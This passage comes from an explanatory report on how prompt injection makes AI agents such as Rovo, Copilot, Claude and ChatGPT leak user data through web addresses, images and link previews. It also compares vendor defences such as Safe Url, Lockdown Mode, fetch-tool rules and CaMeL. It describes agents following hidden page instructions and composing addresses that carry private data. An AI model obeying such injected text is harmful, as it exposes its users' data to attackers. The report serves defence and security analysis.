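| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters | 100% | 100% |
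| Stricter system prompt and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The stricter version of the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands. Delimiters, which are tags that mark where a page's untrusted text begins and ends, made no difference on their own. With both the stricter prompt and delimiters, 17 runs leaked data, compared with 20 for the stricter prompt alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

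The allowlist permitted four domains. The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and ordinary code refused every request. This is the most convincing result in the table, because the defence worked while the model was still following the attacker's instructions. But allowlists are designed to block unlisted domains, so the test confirmed that the code worked without showing whether an allowlist would stop a harder attack. The attacker's domain in the test was plainly not on the list, whereas the leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot went through allowed domains.

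The other filters give weaker evidence. One filter blocked addresses with suspicious endings or with words such as "collect" in the path, and the researchers' own example of an attack address contains "collect". An attacker could have chosen a different word. The researchers call this filter "redirect detection", but this test involved no redirects.

The last two filters have a different problem. As described, they check a request only after the model has written it, so they should not change how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell to 23% with one and to zero with the other. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, but they don't describe the model receiving any information about the filter, so something else in the setup may have changed.

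Lan and colleagues also propose a defence they did not test. Software would label text from web pages as untrusted and track which of the agent's actions that text influenced. If the text influenced an outbound request, the software could block the request or ask the user. This would be useful for agents that have to visit unfamiliar sites, but it requires tracing influence through a model that processes all its text together.

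Few researchers have worked on controlling outbound requests. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists just one paper on the subject.

### Do larger models leak as often?

The experiment made the attack easy. The secrets were already in the model's context, whereas a real agent might first have to search a mailbox for them. The system prompt explained only how to use the tool, and the agent passed the page's text to the model without removing hidden parts. The researchers acknowledge that real products may leak less often.

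They also argue that larger models could leak more, because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on a similar task. A user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden text told the agent to first find a project's budget in a company's internal documents and then send it out with its web tool.

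The success rate ranged from 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 to zero for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it leaked data. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, leaked in 10.1% of attempts, while a Google model with 8 billion leaked in 0.3%. Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger relative of the model in the eBay experiment, leaked in 5.2%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.1% in the eBay experiment, because Rall and colleagues included many disguised versions of the attack that some models may have failed to understand. They also tried each version only once, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

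A model that refuses a plainly worded attack may still follow a reworded one, as Rahman and Kim (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Framing Gap*. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in their 48 valid trials, though they could not determine what protected it. An allowlist again stopped every attack in their tests, as did a design that kept the secret away from the part of the system that read the page. The second design still scored 90% on their measure of usefulness.

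Strong models are also vulnerable to instructions in the pages they read, and these instructions can do more than leak data. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page.

### Coding agents that fetch without asking

Some agents ask for the user's approval before they open a web page. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight widely used coding agents, including whether each one did this. The researchers identify the agents only as A1 to A8 because they were still reporting the flaws they had found to the vendors.

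Four of the eight assistants had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and A4's ran without approval. By default, A4's model had access to information about the computer and the project, along with the contents of any open files. A malicious page could make the agent put any of this in a web address. A4 could also read files outside the project without asking, so an attacker might be able to reach files anywhere on the computer. The researchers list both problems as reported to the vendor and record no fix.

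A1 always asked for approval before using its own fetch tool, but it let extension developers decide whether their tools needed approval. Lee and colleagues looked at the ten most installed extensions that offered tools to the agent, and seven did not ask for approval. One of these was a web search tool from Microsoft. A user who had seen A1 ask before fetching a page could reasonably, but wrongly, have expected it to ask before any web request.

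Vendors considered some of the reported problems intended behaviour and did not plan to fix them. Lee and colleagues think this is largely because the user starts the process, for example by asking the agent to read a page. They reply that searching the web and copying a code project are normal for a developer.

Even if approval works reliably, asking the user about every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, according to Lan and colleagues. They also doubt that users can tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine.

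### Claude's rule about who wrote the address

Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude avoids most of these questions by limiting which addresses the model may open. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation as of early 2026, for instance in the user's message, in a search result or on a page Claude had fetched, so it could not compose a new one.

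In the car example, Claude could open `https://example.com/cars` because the user supplied it. The tool would refuse `https://example.com/cars/London` because that address had not appeared anywhere before Claude wrote it. An attacker could list addresses in advance, but would not know which city to put in them. The tool's code enforces the rule, so it applies even if an attacker tricks the model.

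Willison (2025) thought the ban on composed addresses gave more protection against common attacks than any other part of the design. But he pointed out that developers who build their own products on Claude often put outside material, such as an email, inside the user's message, and the tool accepts any address there.

Anthropic told developers that some risk remained and suggested that those concerned about leaks turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or set an allowlist. The tool also rejected addresses longer than 250 characters, which limited how much data one request could carry.

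In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that one of the permitted sources of addresses undermined the rule. Claude's chat product keeps a short summary of what it has learned about the user from past conversations and adds that summary to every new one. It can also search the old conversations. Paul, a software developer, built a website that got Claude to reveal his name, employer and home town through the fetch tool, while the on-screen conversation looked ordinary. He noted that people use some of these details as answers to security questions.

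The site's owner had written all the links, and Claude was allowed to open links on pages it had already fetched. But Claude's choice of which links to open revealed information about the user to the server. Checking who wrote an address can't prevent this kind of leak when an assistant with access to private data chooses among links that someone else wrote.

Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links, as Willison (2026) reported on 15 July, but paid Paul no reward, saying it already knew of the problem. The drawback is that the tool can no longer move from page to page through a site on its own. The next address has to come from the user or a search. In principle, the tool's choice between search results could still reveal something, but an attacker would first have to get several of their own pages into the results.

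### Two leaks in Atlassian's Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, which holds their internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, along with connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Two security companies reported separate data leaks in Rovo in August 2026.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* appeared on 5 August. Two days later, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described how a link could open Rovo with an attacker's instructions already filled in, much like the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Hacker News (2026) compared the two reports and the public record of RovoBlast at Bugcrowd, a company that handles security reports for other organizations.

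| | Malicious file | Malicious link (RovoBlast) |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | PromptArmor | Varonis |
| What the user did | Uploaded a file and asked Rovo to organise Jira tickets | Clicked one link while signed in |
| What carried the data out | Rovo's tool for opening web addresses | Rovo's web research agent, according to Varonis; the demonstration fetched an image address |
| What was exposed | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | An API key in Confluence; the finders also tested Jira, SharePoint and Outlook |
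| Atlassian's response | Gave the report a case number in May; no confirmed fix by 8 August | Fixed it on its own servers on 8 July and paid $6,000 |

PromptArmor found that the file attack worked because Rovo's tool would open any address without asking the user first, even one that Rovo had just composed from private data. Someone who returned to the chat later would see Rovo's suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the request to that address.

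PromptArmor reports that the attack also worked when the company had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left the tool that opens search results. The Hacker News notes that nobody else has confirmed this finding. Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't explain whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes itself.

PromptArmor calls its attack zero-click, and the label fits because the user only has to give Rovo the malicious file and ask for something, which are both ordinary uses of an assistant. The Hacker News objects to the label because the user still has to take those steps. RovoBlast is not zero-click, because the victim had to click the attacker's link. Rovo showed no warning that the instructions had come from outside.

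Neither report mentions attacks on real companies, and in both cases an attacker could reach only what the signed-in user could open. That could still be a lot, because Rovo can connect to more than 50 other services.

Customers have no patch to install for either problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that a company can't remove Rovo completely. Administrators can block it for particular apps, and some Enterprise customers can also limit it to certain groups of users. On a site with several Jira apps, though, Rovo's chat and search stay available until the administrator has blocked it for all of them. Varonis advises companies to disconnect services they don't need, keep Rovo from accessing legal, financial and personnel files, and turn off its browsing agents if nobody relies on them.

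It is unclear whether Atlassian's July fix affected the malicious file attack. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later, which suggests that the fix dealt with the link but did not change the tool for opening addresses. Claude's ban on composed addresses would have stopped the request in the file attack, because Rovo wrote the address itself. The ban would also have stopped RovoBlast if the research agent made the request, but if the chat window loaded the image, Atlassian would also have needed to restrict images.

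## What do AI vendors now do about automatic loading, and how well does it work?

ChatGPT now automatically loads a web address only if OpenAI has already found that exact address on the public web. Anthropic stops Claude's fetch tool from opening addresses that Claude composed itself, Google's Gemini app doesn't show outside images, and Microsoft combines several filters in Copilot. Most of these rules run in ordinary code, so they can stop a leak even when an attacker has tricked the model. They don't protect products that the company hasn't applied them to, and they are weaker where the last safeguard is asking the user to decide.

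### OpenAI's public-address rule

OpenAI calls its safeguard Safe Url and explained the rule behind it in January 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, so an address it records is unlikely to contain anything a user told ChatGPT.

Before the agent loads an address, OpenAI's software checks whether that exact address is on the list. If it is, the page or image loads automatically. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user before anything opens.

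Suppose a user has told ChatGPT that they live in London and can spend £9,000 on a car. A car website's home page links to its main listings page, so the crawler has recorded the listings page.

| Address the agent wants to load | On the list? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/cars` | Yes | It loads automatically |
| `https://example.com/cars?city=London&budget=9000` | No | The agent has to try another website, or the user sees a warning |

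Both addresses lead to the same server, but the agent composed the second from the conversation, and no public page links to it. The warning shows the address, explains that it may contain information from the conversation, and lets the user copy or open it. The car website receives the city and the budget only if the user opens the link despite the warning.

A harmless address can be missing from the list. The crawler may not have reached a new article yet, and some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. For those websites, OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link. Addresses that users enter themselves are an exception. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats such an address as safe for the rest of the chat.

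### Why an exact address is safer than a trusted domain

EchoLeak and SearchLeak could send data through Microsoft's own servers because a list of trusted domains allows any address on those domains. OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped both image requests, because a crawler could not have seen an address containing text from the victim's mailbox.

A trusted service can also leak data by storing it where an attacker can read it. In January 2026 Willison described such a leak in Superhuman AI, an email assistant whose CSP allowed images from a Google domain. A service on that domain could save data sent in an image's address, and the attacker could then read it. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious email exposed the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

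OpenAI also argues that people visit far more websites than any list of well-known domains can hold, so a strict list would produce constant warnings and users would learn to click through them. An index of individual addresses can cover much more of the web without requiring the system to trust everything on each site.

OpenAI guarantees only that the agent should not quietly leak a user's data through the address it fetches. A page on the list may still contain false information or hidden instructions, and a tricked agent might send data another way, such as by email. OpenAI and Rehberger both accept that small leaks through addresses remain possible, because the agent's choice of public pages can reveal something. Rehberger suggests making such leaks harder by keeping a temporary copy of each page, so that the agent doesn't request the same address repeatedly.

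### Where the rule applies

OpenAI said in March 2026 that Safe Url also covers pages and bookmarks opened in its Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from many websites. Programs in canvas and apps that run inside ChatGPT rely instead on a sandbox that prompts the user for consent to unexpected connections.

When each product has to adopt a rule separately, some may miss it. Rehberger saw this as the main remaining risk in practice. OpenAI disclosed the image leak in the Codex app for macOS about five months after his warning, which suggests his concern was justified.

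There is little public evidence of how often Safe Url prevents a leak. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to follow the instructions, and that Safe Url handles the rare cases in which the model follows them. Its two posts give no figures for either claim. In Rahman and Kim's tests, the ChatGPT product leaked nothing, while the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. Safe Url may explain the difference, but they could not check this.

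### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests more strictly but removes some features. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 for customers on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes the same two stages, while The Hacker News gives June 2026, the date of the wider release, as the start.

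The table follows the current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code in canvas | Users can't give it network access |
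| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps | On personal accounts, OpenAI blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections; in managed workspaces, administrators choose |

Browsing saved copies prevents the agent's page requests from leaking data to a website, because those requests go to OpenAI's own store of pages. Even if the agent requested an address containing the user's city, the website's server would receive nothing. Saved pages and uploaded files may still contain hidden instructions, which Lockdown Mode doesn't remove, so an attacker could still cause the agent to give a wrong answer.

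People who use ChatGPT for current news or long tasks on the web lose a lot in Lockdown Mode. Shopping agents and the personal finance feature don't work either. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and told other users in February that they didn't need it. Users who need a missing feature can turn the mode off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app in a managed workspace, so company administrators have to manage app access themselves. OpenAI advises them to allow only trusted apps. It considers reading from such an app less risky than writing to it, and warns against allowing any write action whose effects an attacker might see. Link previews make it hard to judge what an attacker could see. An administrator might allow ChatGPT to post in a private Slack channel because only colleagues can read it, but Slack's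 server could still contact an attacker's website to preview a link in the message.

Willison (2026) thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good" when it reached personal accounts. It limits the last step of the attack in ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model to recognise a trick. Such code can still have gaps, such as the flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that OpenAI fixed in September. Lockdown Mode also has no effect on Codex's network access, so a developer who turns it on for ChatGPT gets no extra protection in Codex, which can read their source code and keys. Codex has its own network settings, including a list of permitted domains, and OpenAI labels its internet access "Elevated Risk".

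### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI checks whether a web address was public before the conversation, while Anthropic checks whether it appeared in the conversation before Claude tried to open it. Anthropic's rule needs no crawler and works for pages published a minute ago, but it accepts addresses from less trustworthy sources, such as the output of a developer's own tools.

Anthropic had tightened the developer version by November 2026. The fetch tool now also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the developer or the user supplied it in their own text. If a tool repeats Claude's words, an address in them can count as having already appeared, so developers can now exclude particular tools as sources of addresses. They can also exclude pages that Claude fetched earlier, which still count by default, even though in July Anthropic stopped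 Claude's chat product from following links inside such pages.

Anthropic recommended that developers use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Yet in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers, the tool is on by default. Developers can restrict which domains it fetches from, but they can't limit the number of fetches.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists a larger set of measures for Gemini: classifiers that look for hidden instructions, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, removal of outside images and suspicious links, requests for confirmation, and notices to users. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that a central policy engine controls the link rules, the confirmations, and which tools the model may use in sequence.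 Google can then block a new attack with a configuration change, which is faster than retraining a model. A central engine also addresses the problem Rehberger saw at OpenAI, if every product uses it.

Google's protections vary between products. In *The Trifecta*, the security company Tenable found Gemini's answers well protected against leaks through images and links. It then looked for a way to send data out through Gemini's browsing tool, which those protections did not cover. Antigravity restricted its browser to certain domains by default, but Willison noted that the list included a public service where anyone can set up a page that records requests.

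Microsoft's published defences for Copilot combine detection with blocking. Microsoft (2025) names images in a model's answer as one of the main ways data can leak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack of that name got past both detection and blocking. Microsoft has also paid for outside testing. It reports that Casaba Security tested nine versions of Copilot and that Microsoft promptly fixed what the testers found. In 2026, researchers nevertheless found new leaks through Bing and saved files.

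| Company | Main published control | Where it falls short | What customers have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loads only addresses already on the public web | Each product has to adopt it | Whether to use Lockdown Mode, and with which apps |
| Anthropic | Claude's fetch tool refuses addresses that Claude composed | By default it accepts addresses from tool output and fetched pages | Which sources and domains to accept |
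| Google | Gemini removes outside images and suspicious links | Antigravity loaded images and had a weak domain list | Whether to approve certain actions |
| Microsoft | Copilot combines a classifier, a link filter and a list of image servers | Listed servers passed data on | Which agents to allow and what they can open |

Google and Microsoft both use classifiers, but sources differ on how much these help. OpenAI says that systems that screen incoming text do not usually catch well-developed attacks, because spotting one can be as hard as spotting a lie. In Rahman and Kim's tests, however, a separate model asked only whether a text contained an injection caught every reworded version of their attack and raised no false alarms. These findings are compatible because Rahman and Kim tested a fixed set of texts, whereas a real attacker can keep revising an email until it gets through, as happened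 with Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak.

Instructions to the model were less dependable. When Rahman and Kim told the model not to reveal the secret "in any form", the leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero. It rose to 48.8% when they instead listed particular forbidden behaviours without that phrase, though a developer could easily think the list was the more careful instruction.

### Do people read the warnings?

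OpenAI's rule leads to a warning in some cases, and Google also relies on confirmations, so part of the protection depends on how users respond. The best large-scale evidence comes from browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, about a quarter of Chrome's, and 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption.

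People respond to some warnings, and the design of the warning seems to matter a lot. False alarms probably matter too, since many encryption warnings come from honest websites that are badly configured. This is a concern for OpenAI's rule, which will often flag links that contain nothing private. A user who has approved twenty harmless links may not check the next one carefully. The study counted clicks and did not measure whether users paid attention. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the share of users who open a flagged link, so outsiders can't tell which kind of browser warning ChatGPT's resembles.

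ChatGPT's warning shows the whole address, which Antigravity's misleading approval prompt did not. Users may still miss private data in a long address.

Approvals that cover future actions carry another risk, because the software can apply them to commands the user has never seen. SC Media reported a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, that exposed environment variables, the settings where developers often keep access keys. A user who had chosen to always allow one harmless command could unknowingly allow others that an attacker attached to it, even if the user had read the original request carefully. The security company Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June 2025, and Google fixed it on 25 July.

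Vendors can block some actions instead of asking the user about them. OpenAI's software sometimes blocks an address and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Google says Gemini likewise leaves out suspicious emails or files and then tells the user that it excluded some content for security reasons. The user can't cause a leak by responding hastily to that notice, but Gemini may leave out an email the user needed.

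### Tracking which data influenced a request

OpenAI's rule treats an unfamiliar address as suspicious because the software can't tell whether private data went into it. Information-flow control lets software check this by labeling each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. The labels carry over when the agent combines data, and ordinary code compares them with the destination before an outbound request.

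In the car example, the user's city would be labeled as data that only the user and OpenAI may receive, and the text of a web page would be labeled as untrusted. If the agent built an address from the city because of instructions in the page, the request would carry both labels, and the software could block it or ask the user. If the user had instead asked for cars in London on that website, a policy could allow the same address. A crawler's list can't distinguish these cases because the address is the same in both.

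The labelling that Lan and colleagues proposed but did not test is hard to apply because a language model mixes everything it reads. Once a web page and a mailbox are in the same conversation, either could have influenced any word of the answer. To be safe, software would have to put both labels on everything, and the agent would soon be unable to send anything.

Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, got around it by dividing the work between two models. Their system, CaMeL, works in four steps:

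1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task, such as "find the latest email from Anna, take the address of the meeting, add it to the calendar".
2. A second model reads the untrusted email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so instructions in the email can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records the origin of each value, along with who may receive it.
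4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these records against a security policy.

Hidden instructions in the email can therefore corrupt the extracted address, but they can't add a new step to the program. The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that contain injection attacks. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

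A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. But CaMeL's guarantee depends on its policies, which someone has to write for every tool. A policy that let the calendar contact any server would guarantee very little. The design also works badly for requests like "do what Anna's email says", because the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. When a policy forbids an action, the system may have to ask the user, which again risks a hurried approval.

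### Who is responsible for the defaults?

Model makers, app developers and the administrators who configure the apps can each prevent some leaks. Vendors have often left part of this work to their customers. Anthropic tells developers when its fetch tool is unsafe and leaves the decision to them. In one guide, Microsoft addresses administrators and system architects as the people responsible for securing their organisation's agents. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that Google dealt with known risks in Antigravity with a disclaimer.

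Cursor gave a similar answer in 2025. Zenity Labs had shown that a customer's support message, copied automatically into a task tracker, could make the coding assistant send a developer's access token to an outside server. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that users should review each connector before installing it and choose only those that handle trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow in practice, because strangers' text reaches an agent in so many ways. Support desks, for example, have to read messages from the public.

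Vendors can reasonably leave some decisions to administrators. OpenAI can't know which of a company's files are sensitive, or whether its sales team needs an agent that can post messages. Developers can also limit the damage through choices that Google or Cursor can't make for them. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key is worth little.

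Administrators often can't control image loading and link previews, and customers can't be responsible for settings that don't exist or don't do what their names suggest. Copilot Cowork, for example, had no setting to make it ask before messaging its own user, and Rovo kept its tool for opening web addresses when a company turned off web search.

Model makers can't solve the problem alone either. Better training lowers the rate of successful attacks, but Willison argues that stopping 99% of them is a failing grade in security, since an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%. Rehberger reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft's Copilot on Embrace The Red, writing that a company can realistically enforce a limit only on the external communication channel.

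That places most of the responsibility for automatic fetches on whoever writes the software that makes the request. For an image in a chat window, this is the company that built the window. For a link preview, it is the messaging company, though an agent's developer can usually turn the preview off. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build apps around their own models, so they have this responsibility in those apps. Safe defaults there would protect users who have never heard of the problem, including the many who will never open a security settings page.
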